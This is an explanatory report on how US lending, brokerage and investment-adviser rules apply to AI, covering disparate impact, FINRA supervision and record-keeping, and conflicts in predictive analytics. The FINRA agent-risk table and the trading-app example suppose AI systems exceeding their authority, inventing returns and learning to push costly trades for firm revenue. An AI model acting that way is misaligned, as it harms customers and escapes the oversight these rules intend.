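The CFPB had addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In effect, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't explain the model's refusals. In the second, it warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons is the real one. For example, if a model lowered someone's score because of where they shop, the lender could not tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest option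 on the list.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other documents. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it would now issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced compliance burdens. It raised no specific objection to either circular and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final."

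The circulars therefore no longer state the agency's position, but the duty they explained still binds lenders because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The CFPB's 2026 revision of Regulation B concerned other provisions. A lender that ticks the wrong box still violates the requirement to describe the actual factors accurately. Courts may continue to give the withdrawn circulars some weight, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, has published advice for lawyers on how to keep citing them.

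Enforcement is less certain. In the withdrawal notice, the CFPB said it was cutting enforcement to what statutes require. An appeals court has stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the agency's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September, a judge ruled that an earlier attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). These rulings preserve the CFPB's capacity to check loan refusals made using AI but don't require it to check them.

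### Intent, effect and the search for a fairer model

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It includes deliberately using a stand-in for that characteristic, such as refusing applicants from certain ZIP codes to avoid lending to Black borrowers. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended.

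A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. First, the complainant must show that a lender's policy has an unequal effect. The lender must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. If the lender does so, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would meet that need.

For AI, the third step gave lenders a reason to look for alternatives before launch. Developers can often build many models that predict about equally well but make different mistakes, and some of them refuse fewer members of a protected group. To find these, they vary the inputs and settings and compare the results. In this invented example, a lender has 7,500 applicants from group 1 and 2,500 from group 2, and every model approves 6,000 people:

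| Model | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Gap | Defaults among 6,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 180 |
| Y | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 186 |
| Z | 60% | 60% | 0 | 270 |

Model Y approves 225 more people from group 2 than model X does, but has six more defaults. Model Z closes the gap but adds 90 defaults, which the lender could reasonably reject. The hard legal question is whether Y meets the lender's need as well as X does, because people can disagree about how much six more defaults matter.

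Outside home lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race, so testers estimate race from names and addresses. The chosen model doesn't use race to score anyone, but the lender has considered race in choosing the model, which opponents of disparate-impact liability object to.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. That July the OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending examination materials and told examiners to stop looking for it. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes the CFPB's rule as part of this series of federal actions.

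The CFPB proposed the rule in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. On April 22, 2026, it adopted the proposed text unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Since July 21, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not recognize the "effects test," the regulation's term for disparate impact. The CFPB also deleted the passage of the old regulation most directly relevant to AI, which had warned lenders that neutral factors in a credit-scoring system could be challenged under that test. Other changes narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

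Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington, D.C., in May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are businesses, and *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* (National Mortgage News) notes that the rule affects firms that lenders hire to check their compliance. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

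### What the law covers in December 2026

| Law | Loans covered | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | All kinds of credit | Prohibited | Outside the regulation since July 21, 2026; courts may disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Prohibited | Prohibited, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| State anti-discrimination laws | Depends on the state | Prohibited | Prohibited in some states |

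The CFPB can't settle what ECOA means, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. According to a comment that the CFPB summarizes, one federal appeals court has held that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. A private plaintiff can therefore still try a disparate-impact claim. However, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down, so a lender sued over its conduct in 2026 would probably raise that defense.

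State law matters more now that federal agencies have stepped back, and Massachusetts has already applied its law to AI. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, after alleging that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college. National banks are only partly protected from state enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that states can sue them to enforce state fair lending laws.

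If the $50 billion bank uses its AI screening tool for mortgages, it still has to consider unequal effects everywhere in the country. For personal loans, whether it has to do so depends largely on where the applicants live.

### A test of language models on real mortgage applications

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested whether language models judge the same borrower differently in different neighborhoods. They took 8,373 real loan applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from areas of California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They then made a second version of each, keeping the income, debts and loan the same but changing the location to a mostly white area with a similar local income in the same metropolitan region. Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions,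 making 267,936 decisions in total.

When given no instruction about bias, three of the four models refused the minority-area versions more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the Hispanic-area versions and 34.0% of the matching white-area versions.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other," and a lender that passed it on without explanation would have trouble meeting the duty to give specific reasons. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for Black areas in Georgia (52.6% against 45.9%), although the researchers had given it no credit history.

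Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap of 12.0 percentage points fell to 5.6 when the researchers told it to ignore neighborhood demographics, but rose to 14.1 when they told it to act as a fair lending examiner.

These figures probably overstate what a well-run lender would see. The prompts included each area's minority percentage, which no careful lender would use in a credit decision. They left out credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that models with so little financial information may have relied more on the neighborhood. The models were also much smaller than those a bank would probably use.

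*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found almost no gap in a different test, which did include credit scores. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of the same applications with typically Black names. Because the two experiments used different models and different signals of race, neither refutes the other. A bank would have to test its own model on its own applications and check the reasons as well as the approval rates.

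Bias can also enter before the credit decision. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on mortgage paperwork, found that seven models wrongly treated bank transfers as foreign far more often when the sender's name was not English. This mistake could lead to extra checks for some applicants, and a review of the final scores alone might miss the error.

### The case for the change and the case against

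The legal argument is about whether ECOA's wording allows disparate-impact claims. Courts have allowed such claims under statutes that refer to consequences, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB reads that phrase as referring only to the lender's reasons. The plaintiffs reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in the 1971 case that created disparate-impact liability, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). They can also point to a 1976 Senate report on ECOA, which said courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices."

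The Fair Housing Act is a problem for the CFPB. The act's section on home lending doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The agency responds that the court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on an older case about a law whose neighboring words did refer to effects. That distinction is possible, but it requires reading two similar bans on lending discrimination in opposite ways. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the agency.

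On policy, the CFPB worries that lenders afraid of liability will consider race when they design their policies, which ECOA was meant to prevent, or will avoid cheaper and newer methods because they can't predict the effects. *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, likewise predicts less uncertainty and more innovative lending programs. Opponents commented that the agency had given no examples of lenders adjusting their policies by race. Some also argued that credit approvals aren't limited to a fixed number, so helping one group need not hurt another. This is true if a better model finds more good borrowers, but not in the example above, where the number of loans is fixed and each extra approval in one group means one fewer in the other.

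The opponents' argument is strongest when applied to AI. A ban on intentional discrimination works when someone intended to discriminate and that intent can be discovered, but a model trained to predict default can pick up a substitute for race from shopping records or addresses without anyone choosing it or knowing about it. Applicants won't discover this from refusal notices, because each applicant sees only one notice, and every reason in it may be accurate. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions, which lenders can do easily but applicants can't.

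The rule may also save lenders less than its supporters hope. Mortgage lenders and lenders in states with their own disparate-impact laws still need to test their models, as several commenters on both sides noted. Lenders that make only car, card or personal loans in states without such laws have the most to gain, and they no longer have a clear legal reason to look for a model like Y.

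## Broker-dealers: FINRA's supervision, communication and record rules

FINRA has no separate rules for AI, so its ordinary rules on supervision, communications and records apply to a brokerage's use of AI. Most of these duties fall on the firm, but several also depend on a licensed person, and AI makes those the hardest to meet.

Suppose a brokerage gives its customers an assistant that runs on a language model. A customer with $40,000 in cash asks whether a short-term bond fund is safe, and the assistant answers. It then drafts an email suggesting that the customer put $20,000 into a similar fund run by the brokerage's sister company, and a human representative sends the email. The customer replies "go ahead," and the assistant places the order. Both funds trade on an exchange, like company shares.

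### The answer about the fund

Under Rule 2210, everything a firm tells the public must be fair and balanced, without false, exaggerated or misleading claims. Firms are responsible for this whether a person or an AI tool writes the message, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). The assistant therefore can't simply reply that the fund is safe. Bond funds lose value when interest rates rise, and a one-percentage-point rise might reduce this fund's value by about 2%, or $400 on $20,000.

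Who must check the answer, and when, is less clear. A written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication," which a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must normally approve before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence," which the firm can review selectively afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask about the bond fund in a month. If they all get the same stored answer, that answer is a retail communication. If the model writes a new answer each time, the firm could argue that it has sent 1,000 separate pieces of correspondence. The stored answer is safer, because a principal can check it once and know what every customer will read, but it faces stricter rules. Under FINRA's guidance, a chatbot's messages can fall into any category, depending on their nature. It is unclear how different two answers must be to count as separate messages.

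A retail communication also needs no advance approval if it neither makes a recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services. This exception would cover an explanation of how bond funds work, but not the statement "our customers love this fund." But the firm can't know beforehand whether a model's answer will qualify. Approving 2,000 answers a day at two minutes each would take a principal about 67 hours, and customers would have to wait for their replies.

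FINRA acknowledges these difficulties, and on July 9, 2026, it proposed that each firm write its own procedures on which retail communications need approval in advance. The firm would consider eight factors, including the product's complexity and whether the message makes a recommendation, seems tailored to one person or includes performance data. A firm that didn't check everything beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence of both. The brokerage might let the assistant explain bond funds in general, have a principal approve stored text about particular funds, and block comparisons of past performance.

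From 2023 to 2025, firms submitted 4,501 retail communications that they had to file before use, and FINRA found 24% of them noncompliant. The rate was 10% for the 172,898 that firms filed after first use. A principal had to approve the communications in both groups before filing, so approval misses many faults, although some were only technical. FINRA's data don't show how many faults the principals caught, or how much worse communications would be without approval.

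Firms in their first year did much worse, with 69% of their 1,295 filings noncompliant. Letting inexperienced firms decide what to check is therefore the riskiest part of the proposal. FINRA would reduce this risk by still requiring new firms to file widely distributed material before using it, and by starting the one-year period at a firm's first filing.

The comment period on the proposal closed on September 11. FINRA's board and then the SEC must approve any final version. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide after a proposal appears in the Federal Register.

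### When an answer becomes a recommendation

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker-dealer recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer. The firm must understand the investment's risks and costs and have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. It must also disclose important facts and address its conflicts of interest.

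The email is a recommendation because it suggests that the customer buy a specific amount of a named fund. If the sister company's fund charges 0.60% a year and the first fund charges 0.10%, the customer will pay $120 a year instead of $20. The firm needs a good reason for suggesting the more expensive fund, and the representative who sends the email is responsible for it even though the assistant wrote it.

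It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot's answer is a recommendation, because the SEC has no precise test. The SEC considers whether a message could reasonably influence someone to trade and how closely the message fits that person's situation. "This fund holds short-term government bonds" is information, but "For money you need next year, this fund suits you better than stocks" is probably a recommendation, even if the customer only asked a question. A language model can easily move from information to a recommendation because it uses what the customer told it earlier in the conversation. The firm can try to block such answers, or treat every conversation as possible advice and collect the customer's financial details first.

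The regulation applies to the firm as well as to its representatives, so a firm can't avoid it by removing the human representative. It is also the main federal protection in this area, since the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology. In October 2026 the SEC announced examination priorities that include new reviews of broker-dealers' compliance with the regulation (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

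FINRA's July proposal would also drop some specific disclosures from Rule 2210 and rely on the general standard of fairness instead. For example, a retail communication that recommends a security must currently disclose whether its author has a financial interest in that security. Human writers may welcome this flexibility, but software is better at attaching a fixed disclosure to every message than at judging whether a message is balanced.

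### The order

When the customer replies "go ahead," the assistant has an instruction to buy a particular fund for a particular amount. If the customer had written "put my cash somewhere sensible," the assistant would have had to choose the investment, which is an exercise of discretion. FINRA Rule 3260 allows a firm to exercise discretion only if the customer has authorized "a stated individual or individuals" in writing. The assistant is not an individual, so the firm could either name an employee who doesn't make the decisions, which would defeat the rule's purpose, or stop the assistant from choosing investments.

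Rule 5310 requires the firm to use reasonable diligence to get the customer the best price available under current market conditions. At $50 a share, $20,000 buys 400 shares. If the assistant places the order in the evening, when few people are trading, and buys at $50.25 instead of $50.01, the customer pays $96 more.

FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 26-15 in July 2026 to ask for comments on its guidance about this rule. Schroeder (2026), a lawyer at WilmerHale, says the main reason was an SEC proposal to rescind two rules that affect where firms send orders. The consultancy Quadrant Regulatory (2026) lists AI among the other changes that led to the review, and reports that FINRA's preliminary view is that the rule itself still fits. FINRA's view seems right for the assistant, because the customer's price matters in the same way whoever places the order.

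FINRA's latest suggestions would keep the assistant from placing orders at all. On December 7, 2026, it published its 2027 oversight report, an annual account of what its staff see at firms and which practices they consider effective. The suggested safeguards for AI agents include giving them no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The suggestion isn't binding, but a firm that ignores it should expect questions after an accident. The brokerage could instead have the assistant fill in the order and let the customer check and submit it. This takes the customer a few seconds and would catch many errors, such as an extra zero.

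### Supervising an agent that holds no license

Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The firm must assign each registered person to a supervisor and put a registered principal in charge of each type of business. People who recommend securities or take orders from the public generally have to pass an exam and register with FINRA. Software can't register, so the duty to assign a supervisor doesn't cover the assistant. The principal in charge of retail brokerage is still responsible for the assistant because it is part of that business.

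Brokerages have taken orders through websites since the 1990s without licensing the websites. But a principal can find out in advance everything an order form will do, which isn't possible with a language model. In the 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert wrote that AI agents may lack the "transparency and predictability" that traditional supervision assumes.

FINRA has not specified what the responsible principal must know about AI, or whether one person can be responsible for an assistant that holds 10,000 conversations a day. The licensing exams cover securities and the rules on selling them, not language models. In the July proposal, FINRA suggests that firms consider the qualifications of whoever supervises, validates or reviews an AI tool. The brokerage could pair a principal with the authority to switch the assistant off with a technical colleague who can tell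 when that is needed.

The firm might use a second AI system to review the assistant's messages. FINRA accepts such tools as part of a supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. But under the supplementary material to Rule 3110, records of the review must identify the reviewer, and just opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. If the second system clears 9,800 messages and a person reads the other 200, it isn't clear who should be recorded as the reviewer of the 9,800. The firm could record the version of the tool and the principal responsible for it. It should also use a different language model for the review, because a model that would call a bond fund safe may also approve a message that does so.

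A license also gives FINRA a way to deter misconduct, because a representative who misleads customers can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can't deter software this way. It can discipline the firm, and in some cases the principal, but only for failing to supervise reasonably or for breaking another rule. If the assistant misled someone even though the firm had tested it well, there may be no individual to discipline.

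### Which prompts and outputs the firm must keep

FINRA Rule 4511 requires firms to keep the records that FINRA's rules and the securities laws call for, in a format that complies with SEC Rule 17a-4. Under the SEC rule, a firm must keep the communications it sends and receives about its "business as such" for at least three years. Neither rule mentions prompts or AI outputs, so the firm has to work out which of them count as communications.

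| Item | Must the firm keep it? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question and the assistant's answer | Yes, as communications received and sent | Very little |
| Email that the representative sends | Yes | Very little |
| Draft that the representative rejects | Probably not, if nobody else receives it | Whether a draft circulated among colleagues is an internal communication |
| Representative's prompt asking for the draft | Possibly | Whether typing an instruction to software is a communication |
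| Documents the assistant looked up, and its intermediate steps | No general requirement | How else the firm could show the basis for a recommendation |
| The order | Yes, with its terms, account and times | Whom to record as having entered it |

Firms can argue that a prompt is like a database search or an unsaved draft, which they have never had to keep. But a supervisor would learn much more from a representative's prompt such as "Persuade this customer to buy our fund before my bonus is calculated" than from the polite email that followed it.

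Recording the order raises a similar but smaller problem. SEC rules require the firm to record who entered or accepted an order for the customer, or to note that the customer entered it electronically. An order placed by the assistant fits neither description well, but the second applies if the customer presses the button to submit the order.

FINRA has not settled whether firms must keep AI prompts as business records. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of the 2026 oversight report, says monitoring "may include" storing prompt and output logs and tracking which version of a model the firm used and when. InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025) describes the section as pressing firms to clarify their business-record obligations. That leaves each firm to decide whether prompts are records, though FINRA could decide this for all of them.

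In July 2025 SIFMA (2025), the main trade association for broker-dealers, asked FINRA to define which materials firms must preserve, and in particular what "business as such" means. It argued that the spread of digital channels had made a clear definition more urgent. FINRA could issue guidance on the phrase, but only the SEC can change it, because it comes from an SEC rule.

In a question that could lead to some relief, the July 2026 notice asked what difficulties firms have keeping records of "ephemeral" messages, such as account balances and price alerts, that are mainly factual and that systems generate "without human intervention in content creation." Taken literally, that description could also cover many of the assistant's answers. If FINRA relaxes the requirement for balance alerts, it should exclude text written by a language model, because firms can later check a balance against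 the account but can't reliably reconstruct an unsaved answer.

The cost of storage is a weak reason not to keep every conversation. At 10 kilobytes each, 10,000 conversations a day would take up about 25 gigabytes over 250 trading days, which fits on a cheap memory card. Protecting the customers' data, searching the logs and handing them over in lawsuits cost more, but the expense is worthwhile for an assistant that talks to customers. If a customer complains two years later, the supplier may have retired the model, and the log may be the firm's only evidence of what the assistant told the customer.

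Firms can't apply these rules to AI tools that they don't know their employees are using. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends providing approved tools so that staff have less reason to use others. The SEC has recently fined many firms over a similar problem, because their employees discussed business in private messaging apps.

### FINRA's review since 2020

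FINRA published its first long report on AI in June 2020. It covered customer communications, investment processes and firms' internal operations, and set no new requirements. The law firm Baker Donelson's *FINRA’s GenAI Playbook* now calls the report "an early warning shot," though it appeared more than two years before ChatGPT and so predates most of the questions about the assistant.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (June 2024) states that the regulator's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including AI features in products that firms buy from others. The notice created no new duties. FINRA invited firms to request interpretations where a rule was ambiguous and to suggest rule changes.

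FINRA began a general modernization of its rules in March 2025 and published three requests for comment that spring. Many of the responses concerned Rule 2210. FINRA reports that commenters and others considered mandatory approval by a principal "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications. A year later, FINRA (2026) listed the changes it had completed, none of which was specifically about AI. They included new margin rules for day traders and a higher limit on gifts.

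The generative AI section of the 2026 oversight report came out in December 2025. The most common use FINRA found was summarizing documents and extracting information from them, which is much less risky than advising customers. Its suggestions for firms include:

- formal review and approval of each proposed use, by both business and technical experts
- clear policies for developing, using and monitoring AI, with full documentation
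- tests of privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy
- continuing checks of prompts and outputs, including human review and regular checks for errors and bias
- for agents, monitoring of what they can access, records of their actions, limits on their behavior and decisions about where a person must step in

FINRA softened its wording between 2024 and 2025. In Notice 24-09, it wrote that a firm using generative AI for supervision "should address" the model's reliability and accuracy in its policies. In the oversight report, it wrote that the policies "may consider" them. Baker Donelson still advises clients that FINRA expects policies to address these points. This advice is prudent because a firm that reviews its email with an unreliable model would have trouble showing that its system was reasonably designed.

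The same section was FINRA's first discussion of agents in an oversight report. It lists seven risks, all of which could affect the brokerage's assistant:

| Risk | Example with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It buys the fund without anyone approving the purchase |
| Scope and authority | Asked to buy $20,000 of the fund, it sells other holdings to raise the money |
| Auditability and transparency | Nobody can work out why it chose that fund |
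| Data sensitivity | It reveals one customer's holdings to another |
| Domain knowledge | It overlooks the tax due on a sale |
| Rewards and reinforcement | Its developers trained it to increase trading, so it recommends too many trades |
| General risks of generative AI | It invents a past return for the fund |

Ruppert's post also listed the agents that firms were beginning to explore for conversing with customers or staff, writing software, detecting fraud, monitoring trading for manipulation and money laundering, automating routine work, and executing trades. Ruppert asked firms for feedback and set no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* observed that strong supervision, limits on authority and good logs were becoming baseline expectations, although FINRA had not changed its rules.

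FINRA's 2027 oversight report is firmer on AI agents. According to Almazora, FINRA suggests that firms keep agents out of trading systems, narrowly limit their system access, keep detailed logs of their activity and establish clear authority to shut them down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

### Are neutral rules enough?

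FINRA's case for technology-neutral rules is strongest where a rule governs the result for the customer. A misleading answer, an expensive fund or a bad price does the same harm whether it comes from a person or an AI system. Rule 2210's content standards, Regulation Best Interest and Rule 5310 all make the firm responsible for such harm. Separate AI versions of these rules would add little, and firms would argue over which version applied when a representative edited an AI assistant's draft.

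The firms' requests concern procedure, and FINRA has partly accepted them. In proposing to replace the requirement for a principal's approval, FINRA concedes that a rule can be neutrally worded and still suit AI badly. The proposal is reasonable because the eight factors depend more on a message's risk than on how many people receive it. FINRA would trust firms to judge that risk, but it is more cautious with its own tools. It says a person always reviews the output of the generative AI its staff use. Reviewing all output is easier for a regulator summarizing filings than for a brokerage answering thousands of customers, but the brokerage's mistakes reach the public directly.

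Firms have a stronger case for relief on records. They need to know whether an employee's prompt counts as a communication, and a short joint answer from FINRA and the SEC would take little effort. Without one, cautious firms will keep everything and others will keep only what the rules clearly require. Regulators will then have the least evidence about the less cautious firms, which need the most oversight.

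The objection that the rules assume human representatives is also partly right. The law firm Snell & Wilmer writes in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that the line between software and supervised personnel is blurring, and that the burden is shifting from reviewing content to governing "automated conduct." Several rules need a human to work as intended: the customer authorizes a named individual to use discretion, the representative passes an exam, and the reviewer signs for the messages. Making the firm responsible for everything fills the legal gap, but it doesn't replace the judgment and personal accountability these rules were meant to secure.

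Since 2017, FINRA has required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a firm's trading algorithms to register as securities traders, along with those who supervise that work day to day. It could extend this requirement to the employees who decide what an AI assistant may tell customers and which systems it can use. Those employees would have to know the securities rules, and FINRA could bar them for serious misconduct. The requirement wouldn't cover the outside developers who train the language model.

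## Investment advice: conflicts of interest and claims about AI

Investment advisers are firms that people pay to advise them on securities or manage their portfolios. They don't belong to FINRA, but the larger ones register with the SEC. All of them owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest. In July 2023 the SEC proposed stricter rules for advisers and brokers whose software influences investors, its only attempt at a rule aimed at this technology. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the older duties and the laws against fraud and misleading advertising still apply.

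### What the 2023 proposal would have required

When it announced the proposal, the SEC (2023) said it wanted to prevent firms from placing their interests ahead of investors'. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2023), the proposal itself, applied to any "covered technology," meaning an algorithm, model, correlation matrix or similar method that firms use to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investment-related behavior or outcomes. A summary by the law firm Dechert, *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, lists examples ranging from lookup tables to generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

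The rule would have applied whenever a firm used such a technology to engage or communicate with an investor. This included managing the investor's account at the firm's own discretion, as Sidley's *SEC Proposes Sweeping New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* points out. The firm would have had to:

1. identify any interest of its own that the technology took into account
2. test the technology before using it and periodically afterwards
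3. decide whether it put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests
4. if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect

Firms could have kept using a tool after completing the fourth step, but disclosing the conflict to investors would not have excused them from that step. Securities law usually relies heavily on disclosure, but the SEC argued that it might not work here because the software learns from large amounts of data, changes its behavior and contacts investors very often. An accurate description would be long, technical and soon out of date.

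### An app that learns to prompt trades

In a hypothetical case, an adviser has 200,000 clients who place their own trades through its app. Its sister brokerage earns $4 on each trade. The app chooses which message to send, and its developers have trained it to maximize the group's revenue. The trades leave clients no better invested on average, and each trade costs the client $6 in fees and poor prices.

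| Message | Clients who trade | Revenue per client | Cost per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your plan is on track" | 1% | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| "Tech shares are moving fast today" | 6% | $0.24 | $0.36 |

The app tries both messages and learns to send the second. Each time it sends that message, the group earns $48,000 instead of $8,000, and clients lose $72,000 instead of $12,000. Nobody designed the app to encourage pointless trading, and the developers may not know that it does.

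Under the proposal, the adviser would have had to test for this and correct it. It could have eliminated the conflict by removing revenue from the app's goal, or neutralized it by making the app maximize revenue minus *w* times the cost to clients. The second message brings in an extra $0.20 per client but costs the client an extra $0.30, so the app would choose the harmless message if *w* were more than two-thirds.

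A later change to the app can undo the neutralizing, though. Suppose the adviser sets *w* at 0.8, and an employee later adds a message about options trading. If 10% of clients respond with a trade that earns the group $8 and costs the client $8, the new message scores $0.80 − 0.8 × $0.80 = $0.16. The harmless message scores slightly below zero, so the app starts promoting options. The adviser would have to test again after every such change, so removing revenue from the goal would be simpler.

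The existing fiduciary duty may allow the adviser to keep revenue in the app's formula. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The disclosure has to be specific, so writing that the app "may" consider revenue isn't adequate if it always does. An adviser that hasn't examined what its app has learned can't describe the conflict accurately.

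Consent doesn't excuse bad advice, because the adviser also owes a duty of care. The law firm Troutman connects this duty with understanding, testing and monitoring AI tools, and notes that AI has not changed advisers' obligations under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. If the messages amount to advice to trade, and the trades predictably hurt clients, the adviser has probably breached its duty of care, whatever it disclosed.

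If a broker-dealer ran the same app, it would come under Regulation Best Interest, which covers only recommendations. A message such as "Tech shares are moving fast today" might not count as a recommendation because it names no security. The regulation also requires a firm to mitigate incentives that could lead a "natural person" working for it to put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. A broker must therefore control a bonus that rewards an employee for pushing trades, but that particular requirement doesn't apply to software trained to push them.

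| | 2023 proposal | Adviser's fiduciary duty | Regulation Best Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a general prompt? | Yes | Yes, as part of the relationship with the client | Only if the prompt is a recommendation |
| Must the firm test what the app has learned? | Yes, before launch and periodically | In effect, but with no set procedure | No express requirement |
| Can disclosure resolve the conflict? | No | Often, with informed consent | Often, for the firm's own conflicts |
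| Must the advice still be in the customer's interest? | Existing duties would have continued | Yes | Yes, for each recommendation |

The proposal would also have been easier to enforce. An examiner could have asked for the test results, and a missing test would have been a violation in itself. Under the older duties, the SEC generally has to find out what the app did and show that the disclosure was inadequate or the advice was poor.

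There is recent evidence that advisers struggle to disclose even simpler conflicts. Almazora reports that in a June 9, 2026 risk alert, SEC staff described conflicts that advisers had not disclosed or had disclosed in incomplete or misleading ways.

### Objections and withdrawal

Critics objected most to the proposal's breadth. Lawyers warned in a commentary published by Mondaq that the definitions could capture almost every communication with a retail customer, advisory client or fund investor. A spreadsheet that projects retirement savings could have counted as a covered technology, which the firm would have had to assess and document. The ICI, the trade association for investment funds, noted that the SEC wanted essentially identical standards for advisers and brokers, whose existing duties differ. The commissioners had approved the proposal by three votes to two.

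The proposal's legal basis was also doubtful. For advisers, the SEC had relied on section 211 of the Advisers Act instead of section 206, the act's main antifraud provision, even though the Mondaq commentary observed that the rule would have worked like an antifraud rule. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down separate SEC rules on private funds, holding that the relevant part of section 211 concerned retail customers. The conflicts proposal also covered investors in private funds, so at least that part would have been vulnerable.

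On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It wrote in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it didn't intend to adopt final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The agency gave no reason specific to AI. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to undo the previous administration's rulemaking, and quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying that the agency was "returning rulemaking to regular order."

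The objection that the rule was too broad was sound, but it was a reason to narrow the rule. A drafter could have distinguished software that adjusts its messages to raise the firm's revenue from a retirement calculator. A rule limited to retail investors and to systems that learn from their responses would have avoided the problem with private funds and most of the paperwork.

### False claims about AI

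The SEC has been more active against "AI washing," which means exaggerating or inventing a firm's use of AI to attract investors. It doesn't need an AI-specific rule to do this because Section 206 of the Advisers Act already prohibits advisers from defrauding clients. For some violations, the SEC has to prove only negligence, not intent. The Marketing Rule, adopted under the same section, bans advertisements that contain untrue statements of material fact or material claims that the adviser doesn't reasonably believe it could substantiate if the SEC asked.

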